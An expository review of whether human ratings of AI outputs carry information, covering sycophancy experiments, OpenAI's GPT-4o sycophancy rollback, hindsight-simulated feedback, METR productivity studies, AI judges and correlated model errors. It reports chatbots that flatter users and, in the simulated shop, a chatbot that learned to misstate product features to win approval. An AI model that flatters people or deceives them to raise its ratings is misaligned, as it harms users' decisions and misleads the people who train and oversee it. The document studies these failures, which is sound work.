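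The best current models can use this kind of judgment to plan research. In *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), models and 24 human experts directed a series of machine-learning experiments while a separate AI wrote all the code. Measured against the best human attempt at each task, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reached the experts' level with less than half the computing time (the 95% range for its advantage was 1.15 to 4.37 times). Unlike the reviewers of untested ideas, the models and experts saw the result of each experiment before choosing the next, and every task had a quick and reliable score. When the researchers hid the score on four tasks, the efficiency of two other models fell by about half, although with so few tasks the drop could be due to chance.

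People were better than Claude Fable 5.1 at judging whether a result meant anything. The strongest human participants began by measuring how much scores varied when they repeated the same experiment, and then ignored improvements smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment. Developers could probably teach a model to repeat experiments, but the difference shows that choosing good experiments and interpreting them are separate skills.

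### Brain research and world events

By 2024, models had begun to beat experts at predicting published results in other sciences. In *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results*, Luo, Rechardt and colleagues (2024) built a test, BrainBench, from 200 summaries of recent neuroscience papers. Models and neuroscientists saw two versions of each summary, the original and one with changed findings, and had to pick the original. The models averaged 81.4% accuracy and the 171 neuroscientists averaged 63.4%. Counting only answers from people who rated themselves in the top fifth for expertise on the question raised the human average to just 66.2%.

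Wen and colleagues point out that picking a real summary over an altered one is easier than predicting a result from scratch. But BrainBench, unlike the studies of AI research, compared which questions people and models found hard. The correlation was only 0.15 between people and a model, and 0.75 between two models. A second model would therefore tend to repeat the first one's mistakes, while a neuroscientist might catch some of them.

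Suppose that people's errors were completely unrelated to the model's. The odds that the model's answer was right would be about 4.4 to one, and the odds for each neuroscientist's answer would be about 1.7 to one. If three neuroscientists independently rejected the model's answer, their combined odds would be 1.7³, or about five to one, just enough to overrule it. In practice it would take more than three, because neuroscientists share assumptions. The correlation of 0.15 may also be too low, because the accuracy of a limited number of people on a single question is a noisy measure of its difficulty.

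Forecasts of world events give the most recent comparison of people with models. ForecastBench, an ongoing test, scores each forecast by the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. Someone who gives an event a 70% chance scores 0.09 if it happens, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reports that in October 2025 superforecasters, who have a record of exceptional accuracy, scored 0.081 and the best model scored 0.101. The typical member of the public had dropped from second place to 22nd in a year as models overtook them.

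By July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* listed several AI systems whose accuracy was statistically indistinguishable from that of superforecasters. But the superforecasters had last made predictions for the test in 2024, so the institute had to estimate how they would have done on newer questions. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objects in its reply, *Not So Fast*, to comparing the models with superforecasters across this two-year gap.

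Live tournaments avoid this problem. They also prevent a model from finding the answer online, which it could do if tested on past events. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, runs tournaments in which professional forecasters and AI systems predict the same future events. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals beat the best AI team by about 20 points per question. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that they led by 0.26 points in the summer of 2026, a difference that could easily be luck. Individual professionals still took the top four places. The near tie also depended on choosing good systems for the AI team, since a team of all 274 systems lost to the professionals by 12 points.

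These professionals aren't typical raters, because platforms select them for their past accuracy, which few developers measure when they hire people to judge AI outputs. Knowledge of a subject may be about as useful as a record of accurate forecasts. Experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate on 38 questions about risks such as AI, climate change and pandemics, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. Despite the tie on Metaculus, the professionals' forecasts may still contain information that the models' forecasts lack.

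### Ruling out the absurd

Even raters who can't pick the best of several good ideas might be able to reject the hopeless ones. Suppose 10 of 1,000 proposals would work and testing each one takes 100 hours. If a reviewer rejects 80% of the proposals that would fail and 20% of those that would work, 198 failures and eight successes remain. This loses two good ideas but cuts the testing from 100,000 hours to 20,600. The filter is worth having even though it lets through about 25 failures for every success.

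There is little direct evidence that people can judge which of a capable model's proposals are plausible before they are tested. In Si and colleagues' study, low early scores didn't reliably identify the ideas that would fail. But both the experts and the AI agent had been asked for projects that someone could finish in three months, so probably few of the ideas were absurd. When the *IdeaTaste* reviewers doubted AI proposals that resembled no human paper, they may have been right, or they may have distrusted the proposals because they were unfamiliar. To find out, someone would have to carry out some of the proposals that reviewers rejected.

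Filtering proposals by how plausible they seem to people also becomes less useful as models improve. A model that can recognize an absurd proposal won't submit it, so reviewers are left with proposals whose flaws are hard to see. Using plausibility ratings as a training reward would make this worse, since the model would learn to produce ideas that look as if they will work. Reviewers might do better answering specific questions, such as whether the dataset exists or who would pay for the evaluation, though a model could answer many of those too.

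The evidence is better for asking people whether a prediction can be trusted. *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) contains 405 questions about the results of recent experiments in physics, chemistry and biology. Specialists in each subfield got about 20% right, and 15 models, the newest from late 2025, got between 14% and 26%. Both the specialists and the models also rated, from 1 to 5, how feasible it was to predict each result without running the experiment.

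The specialists were right about 5% of the time when they thought a result was unpredictable and about 80% when they thought it was very predictable. The models were right about 20% of the time whatever rating they gave. The specialists' ratings also predicted when the models would be right, which the models' own ratings did not. The specialists' ratings would therefore give a developer useful new information, even though their answers were no better than the models'.

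A laboratory could use such ratings to decide which of a model's predictions to rely on and which to test, but it could rely on only a small share. The specialists' overall accuracy was 20%, so they can't have put more than about a fifth of the questions in the group where they were right 80% of the time. They may also have rated multiple-choice questions as more predictable than questions that asked for a number, and models were also more accurate on multiple-choice questions. In that case, the question format alone would provide some of the information in the specialists' ratings.

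A model's reliability may also be easier to judge from how well it predicts text than from its ratings of itself. On BrainBench, Luo and colleagues measured a model's confidence by the difference in how well it predicted the wording of two versions of a summary, and this did track its accuracy. Newer models may also be better at rating themselves. *Science Prediction Universe* (2026) tests several of them, including GPT-6 Astra, on laboratory results that stay hidden until the model has submitted its prediction. If specialists rated the predictability of the same experiments beforehand, comparing their ratings with the models' own confidence would show whether the specialists' ratings still add anything.

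## Are ratings better when given after the consequences are known?

People who can't predict whether a plan will work can often say afterward whether it did. Someone who asks a chatbot how to fix a dripping tap may know too little about plumbing to judge the instructions, but after following them, they can report whether the tap still drips. That result wasn't available when the model wrote the answer, so the report can add information even if the model can answer plumbing questions far better than the user can.

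Evidence about a consequence can come from a prediction, a report or a measurement. People make predictions before they know the result. In *When AI Gives Advice*, experts ranked AI-written advice as more effective than the most popular human replies on Reddit, but they were judging from the text how well the advice would work. A report comes from someone who has lived through the result, such as the owner of the tap. A measurement, such as the amount of water a bucket collects under the tap overnight, records the result without relying on anyone's impression.

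How much we can learn about an answer from a user's report depends on what else could have caused the result. If good instructions stop the drip 90% of the time and bad ones 30%, a report that it stopped triples the odds that the instructions were good, and a report that it didn't divides them by seven. But if the drip stops 80% of the time even with bad instructions, a report that it stopped raises the odds by only an eighth, even if the user is just as honest and observant.

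### Advice that pleases at once

Flattery shows most clearly how an immediate rating can differ from a later benefit. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) studied how flattery affects people who ask for advice about a conflict. In one experiment, 804 participants imagined themselves in one of four disputes from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. The forum's users had judged the poster to be in the wrong, but GPT-4o had sided with the poster. Each participant read a reply that either approved of their behavior or criticized it.

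In a second experiment, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with GPT-4o for eight rounds. The researchers instructed one version of the model to treat the user's actions as justified and another to treat them as unjustified.

People who received approval became more convinced that they were right. On a seven-point scale, they rated their own behavior 2.04 points higher than the criticized group did in the imagined disputes and 1.04 points higher in the real ones. They were also less willing to apologize or make other amends, by 1.45 points in the imagined disputes and 0.49 points in the real ones. Yet they rated the replies' quality about 9% higher in both experiments, trusted the model more and said they were more likely to use it again.

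Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) published a longer version under the same title in *Science*, with a third experiment. They told some of its 801 participants that a person had written the reply and others that an AI had. Participants thought less of the reply when they believed it came from an AI, but the researchers found no sign that flattery swayed them less. The longer version also reports that, in messages to the other person in the dispute, about 75% of people who had read criticism apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read approval.

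These experiments show that ratings given on the spot reward approval, but nobody checked whether participants later made up with the other person. The experiments also compared approval only with criticism, not with a neutral reply. In the real conflicts, the critical model condemned people whatever they had done, so someone who had behaved reasonably would be right to give it a low rating.

In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) added a neutral model and followed people for three weeks. They randomly assigned 1,364 American adults to a flattering, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o, or to no AI at all. Those with an AI had 12 conversations about personal matters, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, which the researchers chose because uncritical approval could do harm.

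After each conversation, users of the flattering model felt better, felt more understood and found the conversation more helpful than users of the other two models did. They were also more intent on acting on the advice. A developer with only these ratings would have concluded that the flattering model was the best of the three.

After three weeks, the flattered group did no better than users of the neutral model on the measures the researchers had hoped might improve. They felt no better understood by other people and were no more willing to accept that they might be wrong. They were also slightly less satisfied with their social lives (5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70), though they spent about as much time with others. The researchers had registered social satisfaction as an exploratory measure, so that result needs repeating.

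Researchers could detect that effect only by comparing randomly assigned groups. No individual user could have reported it, because someone who rates their social life at 5.5 cannot know that it would have been 5.7 after three weeks with a different chatbot.

Ibrahim and colleagues also let 500 people try all three versions without labels and choose one to keep talking to. The flattering version was the choice of 54.6%, compared with the third expected by chance. People who chose it were especially likely to say it had understood them best, but they cited useful advice no more often than people who chose the others. Warning raters about flattery may not help much. Earlier studies cited in *Alignment Without Understanding* (Du, Xie and colleagues, 2025) found that people think better of a computer that flatters them even when they recognize the praise is insincere.

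### The update that users liked

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o and began withdrawing it three days after completing the release. The updated model flattered users, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Among other changes, the company had added a reward based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

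Before OpenAI released the update, its automatic tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some of the experienced staff who talk with each new model before launch said this one felt slightly off. They did not identify flattery as the problem, and some were more concerned about tone and style. OpenAI released the update based on the users' positive response and later called that decision "the wrong call".

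The testers noticed something that the users' ratings did not show, but the case is weaker evidence for expert intuition than it seems. OpenAI does not say how often its testers have felt uneasy about an update that turned out to be fine. If testers express vague doubts before most launches, their doubts about this one were little evidence of a problem.

The users' ratings also had some value, since OpenAI still considers a thumbs-down a good sign that something went wrong. Similarly, most of the errors that hurried translation raters marked were real, but the absence of a marked error was weak evidence that a translation was correct. OpenAI's mistake was partly about timing. In its first statement, quoted in Willison (2025), OpenAI said that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

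### Rating an answer after seeing the result

Developers could instead ask for the rating after the user has acted on an answer. Real outcomes can take a long time to obtain, as when researchers spent about 100 hours on each idea so that reviewers could judge the results. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) therefore proposed simulating them. After the chatbot gives advice and the user makes a decision, another model simulates what happens next, and the rater sees that outcome before judging the chatbot. Training continues as in ordinary RLHF.

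Their main test was an imaginary shop. A shopper needs a product with a certain feature, such as a television with 8K resolution, and can choose one of three products or buy nothing. The chatbot can see a table of the products' features, but the shopper has to ask. Buying nothing scores 0, and buying a product without the required feature scores −1. A suitable purchase scores

lowest price of a suitable product / price paid.

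A shopper who pays $1,600 when another suitable television costs $1,000 therefore scores about 0.63.

During a small chatbot's training, a language model played both the shopper and the rater. When the model rated the chatbot immediately, the chatbot learned to claim that products had features they lacked. The average rating reached 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, while the average purchase scored −0.71. Since only an unsuitable purchase scores below zero, at least 71% of the simulated shoppers must have bought something that didn't meet their needs. When the model rated the chatbot after the simulated outcome, the average rating was lower, at 0.41, but the average purchase scored higher, at 0.18.

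Liang and colleagues then had 200 people use chatbots trained in these two ways. Participants rated the chatbot right after their decision and again after buyers learned whether the product met the requirement. Buyers could then return it.

| | Chatbot trained on immediate ratings | Chatbot trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (out of 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
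| Purchase score | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate, based on returns | 64% | 23% |

The participants' first ratings were almost the same for both chatbots, although one was far more likely to mislead them. Their second ratings clearly distinguished the two. They didn't need to know anything about televisions to give useful feedback, because they learned from the outcome what they couldn't check before.

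Training on hindsight ratings from the shopping task also seemed to make the model more truthful on other tasks. Its average accuracy on a set of tests for invented facts rose from 44% to 50% after this training, but fell to 43% after training on immediate ratings.

### How long to wait, and who supplies the outcome

Liang and colleagues also worked out how much a rater can miss by judging too early. They assume that each later step counts for a fixed fraction γ of the one before it. If R is the difference between the best and worst possible reward in one step, then waiting N steps leaves an error in the comparison between two chatbots of at most

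γ^(N+1) × R / (1 − γ).

With γ = 0.9 and R = 1, the chatbots can differ by at most 10 points. After 10 steps, up to 3.1 of those points are still unseen, and after 50 steps, less than 0.05. Waiting long enough therefore makes the error as small as one likes, but only because the formula gives distant consequences very little weight. If a chatbot persuades a 25-year-old not to save for retirement, the most important outcome is 40 years away, and few people would want to discount it to almost nothing.

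Simulating the consequences avoids the wait, but a model then has to predict them. Liang and colleagues argue that this is safer than having the rater guess. A chatbot can persuade a rater to expect a good result, but exaggerating doesn't raise its rating if the simulator never sees what it said. They tested this by using the chatbot's own underlying model as the simulator. The average purchase scored 0.12, compared with 0.18 with a larger simulator and −0.71 with immediate ratings.

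Keeping the simulator separate from the conversation removes the reward for exaggeration, but it doesn't correct errors that the chatbot and the simulator share. Suppose both wrongly predict that a home remedy cures an infection. The chatbot recommends it, the simulated patient recovers, and the rater approves. Every rater would see the same false recovery, so their ratings would share the same bias.

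A simulated outcome also adds no new evidence about the world. The simulator can work out consequences that the rater would have missed, but only from what it learned in training and what the developer gives it. The rater can still add a reaction to the outcome, such as how much they would mind a television without 8K. That is an authority judgment, and simulation may help people make it by giving them something definite to react to. The developer needs results from real patients to learn whether the remedy works.

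The shop was also unusually easy to simulate because its table of features specified whether a television had 8K resolution. There is no similar table for how someone will feel a year after leaving a job.

### Developers who misjudged their own speed

In the shop, people learned the outcome from someone else. When they have to judge for themselves how much an AI has helped, their experience can mislead them. The best-known example is a 2025 experiment by METR, an organization that evaluates AI models. According to METR's description, quoted in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*, sixteen experienced software developers completed 246 tasks on projects they had worked on for an average of five years. METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI.

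METR (2026) reports in a February update that the developers took 19% longer when they could use AI, with a margin of error from 2% to 39%. According to METR's (2026) report on a later survey, they overestimated AI's effect by about 40 percentage points, so they must have thought it had made them roughly 20% faster.

These experts were reporting on their own work, which they had just finished. But they never did the same task both with and without AI, so they had to imagine how long the other way would have taken. A developer can reliably report that a program now runs, but can only estimate how much sooner it runs because of AI.

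The result describes tools from early 2025, and METR believes that AI was probably helping developers more by early 2026. A second experiment, begun in August 2025, included 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Ten developers who had also taken part in the first experiment finished 18% faster with AI, and the newcomers finished 4% faster, but both margins of error include a slowdown.

METR considers even these figures unreliable, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and between 30% and 50% of those who took part said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One developer avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without it. The experiment therefore missed many of the tasks where AI was likely to help most. A pay cut from $150 to $50 an hour probably discouraged people too. Even when memory and flattery aren't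 a problem, a measurement can fail because people who depend on a tool may refuse to work without it.

Surveys avoid that problem but again rely on imagined comparisons. In early 2026, METR asked 349 technical workers how much AI had helped them. The median answer was that it had made them three times as fast but only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on how METR asked about value. Both answers could be sincere, because a researcher who uses AI to build an elaborate chart in minutes instead of days may count those days as saved even though the chart was never worth making by hand.

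METR's staff gave lower estimates of value than any other group in the survey. They may have been more realistic because they knew about the earlier developers' mistake, or they may have overcorrected for it. METR also looked closely at seven people who had reported gains of at least tenfold on two or more questions about value. It could inspect public work by two of them and concluded that both had overstated their gains.

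### Whether advice improved people's lives

Advice about work, health or relationships matters more than advice about a television, but its effects are much harder to trace. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest trial described here, with 2,302 people in Britain. Most discussed a personal problem with GPT-4o for 20 minutes, while a comparison group chatted with it about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, the researchers asked everyone about their well-being and whether they had followed any advice.

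About 75% of the people who had discussed a problem said they had followed the model's advice, including 62% of those with the most serious problems. However, 59.5% of the people who had talked about hobbies, with a chatbot that had no instructions to give advice, also said they had followed its advice. Some may have taken up a suggestion about a hobby, while others may have remembered the conversation too favorably or counted something they would have done anyway. People can defend a choice they never made just a minute after choosing, so their memories of a conversation two weeks earlier deserve some caution.

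The advice didn't produce a lasting gain in well-being over the chat about hobbies, but it may still have been useful. Someone may have gotten a raise or seen a doctor without becoming measurably happier, and the trial had no control group without a chatbot. Asking about the particular problem ("Did you ask for the raise, and did you get it?") would probably reveal more about the advice than asking about life in general.

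Talking about a problem lowered people's short-term well-being compared with talking about hobbies. Immediate feelings can therefore make a conversation seem better or worse than it was. A chatbot trained to leave people in a good mood might learn to flatter them, or to change the subject whenever they brought up something painful.

Later ratings can also change for reasons unrelated to the quality of the advice. Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), in *Tailored to you*, had 992 people seek relationship advice from a chatbot on five consecutive days. Some used a version that remembered earlier conversations or knew personal details from a survey, and others used one that started afresh each day. How useful people found the chatbot, and how close they felt to it, depended more on repeated use than on whether it knew anything about them. A rating collected after a week of use will therefore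 partly reflect how used to the chatbot people have become, as well as how good its advice was.

Random assignment separates these influences, since both groups have the same amount of time to get used to their chatbots, but it takes many people to detect a small effect. The difference in social satisfaction that Ibrahim and colleagues found was about 0.2 standard deviations. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of that size at the usual 5% level, a trial needs about

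2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.2² = 392

people in each group. A company with millions of users can easily run such a trial to compare two versions of a model. It can't run one for every pair of answers, and those are what a reward model learns from. If the better version's users had 12 conversations each, the trial would show that something in those conversations helped, but not which answer deserved the credit.

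A single answer is easier to judge when its consequences come quickly and have few other causes. A user can say the same afternoon whether a formula fixed their spreadsheet, and the developer can connect that report to one answer. A user who asked whether to move in with a partner may not know for years whether the advice was good, and even then can't say how the other choice would have turned out.

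## How can one test whether a kind of rating still carries information?

A developer can check a user's rating of a spreadsheet formula by running the formula. Many other ratings are harder to check, but a developer can still test them before using them to train a model. The developer needs more than one test, because each misses errors that another would catch.

In a hypothetical example with invented figures, a company's chatbot answers questions about income tax. The company pays crowd raters to spend five minutes on each answer and say whether it is correct, and it wants to know whether these ratings are still worth buying.

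### Scoring ratings against gold labels

The most direct test is to compare the crowd's verdicts on a sample of answers with the right answers, as worked out by a tax accountant who hasn't seen those verdicts. For some questions, tax software or a later decision by the tax office could supply the right answer instead.

Suppose half the sampled answers are correct, so that guessing would give 50% accuracy. To have an 80% chance of telling 60% accuracy from guessing at the usual 5% significance level, the company needs

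n = [(1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84 × √(0.6 × 0.4)) / (0.6 − 0.5)]² ≈ 194 answers.

The 1.96 corresponds to the 5% level and the 0.84 to the 80% chance. If the raters' true accuracy is 75%, 29 answers are enough, but if it is 55%, the company needs about 780. Ten ratings of one answer can't replace ratings of ten answers, because the raters may all make the same mistake.

Accuracy alone is misleading when most answers are correct. If the chatbot is right 90% of the time, a rater who approves everything is 90% accurate but provides no information about which answers are correct. The company should compare how often raters approve correct answers with how often they approve wrong ones. But a random sample of 194 answers would contain only about 19 wrong ones, too few for a precise comparison.

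### Planting errors

The company can create more wrong answers itself. It takes 200 answers that an accountant has confirmed, changes a detail such as an income limit in half of them, and mixes all 200 into the raters' normal work. The unaltered half shows how often raters object to correct answers. If they object to 40 of the altered answers and 10 of the unaltered ones, an objection multiplies the odds of an error by four.

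This test covers only the errors that someone thought to plant. A changed number may also be easier to spot than a mistake the chatbot makes by itself, especially if training has favored mistakes that raters overlook. The test would be more realistic if it used errors that earlier versions of the chatbot made and accountants found.

### Asking again, and asking other people

Without any gold labels, the company can show raters the same answers a few weeks later. If a rater gives the same verdict a share *a* of the time and doesn't remember the earlier verdicts, the rater's accuracy can be at most

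(1 + √(2a − 1)) / 2.

A rater who gives the same verdict on 82% of repeated items is right at most 90% of the time, and possibly far less often. For example, many people believe that a raise into a higher tax bracket means paying the higher rate on their whole income, when that rate applies only to the part above the threshold. A rater who believes this may reject the correct explanation every time.

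Comparing the crowd with accountants could expose that misconception. Noise alone makes two pools disagree on some answers, so the company should look for a pattern, such as a cluster of disagreements about tax brackets. The comparison can't show which pool is right or reveal mistakes that both pools make.

### Optimizing against the ratings

Ratings can look good on ordinary answers and still fail in training, as when RLHF raised approval without raising correctness. The company can check for this on a small scale. It trains a reward model on the ratings, has the chatbot write sets of four, 16 and 64 answers to each question, and has accountants check the highest-scoring answer in each set. If the ratings are useful, these top answers should be more accurate in the larger sets. If only their scores rise, the reward model is rewarding something other than correctness.

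This test can find rare flaws. Suppose one answer in 1,000 has a flaw that always earns the top score. A sample of 194 ordinary answers has an 82% chance of missing the flaw. But a set of 64 candidates has a 6% chance of including it, and the flawed answer would then win, so about 12 of 194 winning answers would have the flaw.

The raters should judge the winning answers too. If they approve the wrong ones, the raters themselves are missing the errors. If they reject the wrong ones, the reward model has learned their ratings badly, and more data might help. Choosing the best of 64 answers selects for high reward less strongly than full training does, so the company would need to keep checking as training goes on.

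### Does the rating improve the model's own prediction?

Even accurate ratings may be redundant if the chatbot can already predict which of its answers are correct. Suppose the chatbot assigns each of 1,000 answers an 80% chance of being correct, and the accountants find that 800 are correct.

| | Rater approves | Rater rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 560 | 240 |
| Wrong answers | 80 | 120 |

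These ratings carry information, because 87.5% of the approved answers are correct, compared with 66.7% of the rejected ones. This is true even though the raters judge only 68% of the answers correctly, while accepting every answer would be right 80% of the time.

The company can measure the benefit of the ratings by how much they reduce prediction error, the average of −log₂ of the probability given to what turned out to be true. If the company predicts 80% every time, the error is 0.72 bits. If it predicts 87.5% for approved answers and 66.7% for rejected ones, the error is 0.68 bits, so the ratings reduce the error by about 0.04 bits per answer. With real data, the company would fit one prediction rule with the ratings and one without, then compare their errors on answers not used for fitting. Otherwise the rule with more inputs could look better by chance.

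Shah, Mandal and Azhar (2026), in *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value*, made this comparison with five radiologists and an AI that classifies chest X-rays. Adding a radiologist's reading reduced the prediction error by an average of 0.56 bits. That figure probably overstates what the radiologists knew about disease, because the gold label was the majority view of the other four. A reading that predicted colleagues' opinions therefore reduced the error even if those opinions were wrong. The combined prediction could also correct a general tendency of the AI to over- or underdiagnose, which the AI-only prediction could not.

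Better predictions don't always lead to different decisions. If the tax company sends out every answer that is more likely right than wrong, the ratings change nothing, because even the rejected answers are 66.7% likely to be correct. If it requires 75% confidence, it will withhold the rejected ones. Shah and colleagues looked at the tenth of cases where a radiologist and the AI disagreed most. The radiologist's reading left the decision unchanged in 11% of these cases when acting required a probability of disease above 50%, and in 97% when it required a probability above 83%. This limitation matters most for reviewing individual answers. In training, many ratings that are each too weak to change a decision can still add up.

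A company that only wants to know whether the ratings add anything can use a simpler test from *Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023). The test pairs answers that the model considers equally likely to be correct, then swaps the two ratings in randomly chosen pairs. If the ratings contain no information beyond the model's confidence, the swaps should lower their accuracy about as often as they raise it. After repeating the random swaps many times, the company checks whether the original ratings were more accurate than nearly all the shuffled versions.

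Alur and colleagues applied the test to emergency-room doctors deciding whether to admit patients with acute gastrointestinal bleeding. They paired patients who had similar values for the nine inputs to a standard risk score. The doctors' decisions contained information missing from those inputs, even though the score was arguably more accurate than the doctors. The doctors might therefore improve on any algorithm limited to the same inputs. The tax company's version pairs answers by one model's confidence, so its result would hold only for that model. The company would have to repeat the test whenever it upgraded its chatbot.

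### When an AI judge may replace a rater

An AI judge might supply similar ratings more cheaply. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes a way to decide whether it is good enough. At least three people and the AI rate the same items, usually 50 to 100. The developer then sets aside one person at a time and counts how often the AI agrees with the remaining people at least as well as that person does, and how often that person agrees with them at least as well as the AI does.

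The AI can do slightly worse than a person and still win, because it is cheaper. The suggested allowance is 10 percentage points against crowd raters, 15 against trained raters and 20 against experts. The AI wins against a person if its shortfall is significantly smaller than the allowance, and it passes the test if it wins against at least half of the people.

Suppose three accountants rate 100 tax answers. The AI does at least as well as one of them on 82 answers, and that accountant does at least as well as the AI on 88. The AI wins this comparison despite trailing by six points, because the allowance against an expert is 20 points. Against a crowd rater the allowance is 10 points, and the same result would not be enough because the true gap could easily be larger than that. The test therefore gives the AI the most leeway against experts, whose judgment is likely to be best.

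Calderon and colleagues tested six models on ten collections of ratings, and at least one model passed the test on nine of them. Results also varied between questions about the same material. With photographs of skin lesions, the models passed the test on questions about color but did poorly on asymmetry and irregular borders. A developer should therefore test each question separately.

The method requires the same people to rate every item, which is uncommon in crowd work. *ALTRA-TEST* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, November 2026) removed this requirement. Its version repeatedly draws three human ratings per item at random and replaces one of them with the AI's. The AI passes if the developer can be confident that the replacement raises disagreement by less than 10%. About 100 items are often enough. Across 18 models and 20 collections, AI judges passed in 71 of 201 combinations with a standard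 prompt, and in 95 with the best prompt for each.

### What a pass proves when people set the standard

Both versions measure agreement with people, not correctness. Calderon and colleagues prove that when raters choose between categories, the ideal judge under their test always gives the raters' majority verdict. If most of the tax raters misunderstand brackets, an AI that shares their misconception will score better than one that knows the rule.

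Omar and colleagues acknowledge that their test can't detect errors the AI shares with people. It also can't show that the ratings are worth reproducing. When people hardly agree with one another, replacing one of them with random guesses makes little difference. In simulations, a random judge began to pass when human agreement fell below 0.1, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They recommend using the test only when agreement is at least 0.2, and most of their preference datasets comparing AI outputs fell below that.

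One of the collections, a set of small photographs, had independent gold labels. Nine combinations of model and prompt were at least as accurate as the average person, and eight of them passed. None of the 36 less accurate combinations passed. But people were right 94% of the time on these photographs, so there were few human errors for an AI to share.

A pass also doesn't justify replacing all the human raters. The newer test replaces only one rating in three, and three copies of the same AI would tend to make the same mistakes.

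### Sending experts where models disagree

The accountants can't check everything, so the company might have several models judge each answer and send the accountants the ones on which the models disagree. In September 2026, He, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree*, tested this idea on transcripts of mathematics tutoring. Two education experts had spent six months writing a codebook, a set of rules for sorting tutors' remarks into 30 categories. The researchers took an early version and had models from six companies apply it to 6,595 remarks. They measured disagreement on each remark by

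D = −(sum of p × log₂ p) / log₂ 6,

where p is the share of models that chose each category. D is 0 when all six agree, 0.39 when they split evenly between two categories, and 1 when all six differ.

Each expert labeled 60 contested remarks and explained the choices, which took about three hours. Another model used the explanations to rewrite the codebook. Under the rewritten codebook, the six models' combined labels matched the experts' on 64.9% of 4,032 other remarks, compared with 53.4% under the early codebook and 57.8% under the one the experts had finished themselves. When the experts instead edited rules that a model had drafted, the labels matched only 53.7% of the time.

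The study is good evidence for having experts explain individual cases, but weaker evidence for choosing cases by disagreement. The main comparison did not include randomly chosen remarks, which might have worked as well. The experts had already spent six months on the project, so they may have explained their choices better than newcomers would.

### Errors that models share

Choosing cases this way misses any case where all the models make the same mistake. Shared mistakes are common. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies.

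Adding judges therefore helps less than one might expect. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models judge whether one sentence followed from another, with the majority view of 100 people as the gold label. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which makes nine judges worth about

9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) = 2.2

independent votes. The corresponding figure for human raters was 5.8.

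All nine models agreed on 319 of 1,000 items, and they were wrong on 29 of those 319. Their majority vote was wrong on 280 of the 1,000, so an expert who checked every item on which the models disagreed would have seen about 90% of the errors. But that expert would have had to check 681 items, in a sample chosen to include many on which people disagreed. An expert with time to check only 60 would have seen a small share of the errors.

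The type of question also matters. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, a 2026 comparison of 67 models, found some open-ended mathematics and programming problems that every model got wrong, but almost no multiple-choice questions that every model got wrong. Chatbots mostly give open-ended answers, so multiple-choice tests may make disagreement look like a better safeguard than it is.

Using models from different developers doesn't solve the problem. If two judges each accept 20% of false claims and their errors are unrelated, both will accept the same false claim 4% of the time. If their errors have a correlation of 0.3, the figure is

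0.2 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 8.8%,

so 44% of each judge's errors go unchallenged. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, measured this in pairs drawn from 15 models, using simple classifiers that read a verdict from each model's internal activity. Disagreement exposed only about two-fifths of the more accurate model's errors. With one type of classifier, pairing models from different families reduced the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. The models could not reason step by step before judging, so these figures may not hold for models that do.

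Some shared errors can be detected without gold labels. The tax company can ask two models separately whether a higher bracket applies to all of a person's income and whether it applies only to the part above the threshold. If both models answer yes to both questions, they share at least one error. But models that consistently repeat the misconception will answer yes to the false claim and no to the true one, and this test can't distinguish those answers from correct ones.

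The company should therefore reserve some of the accountants' time for checking randomly chosen answers on which the models agree. If 5% of those answers are wrong, a sample of 60 has a 95% chance of containing at least one error.

### Testing judgments that have no gold label

Suppose the company also asks users whether they prefer a two-sentence answer or the full calculation. Because no accountant can mark that preference wrong, the company can't compare it with a gold label, plant errors for users to catch, or test whether optimizing for it raises a gold score. It can check only whether users' preferences are consistent and whether users stand by them later.

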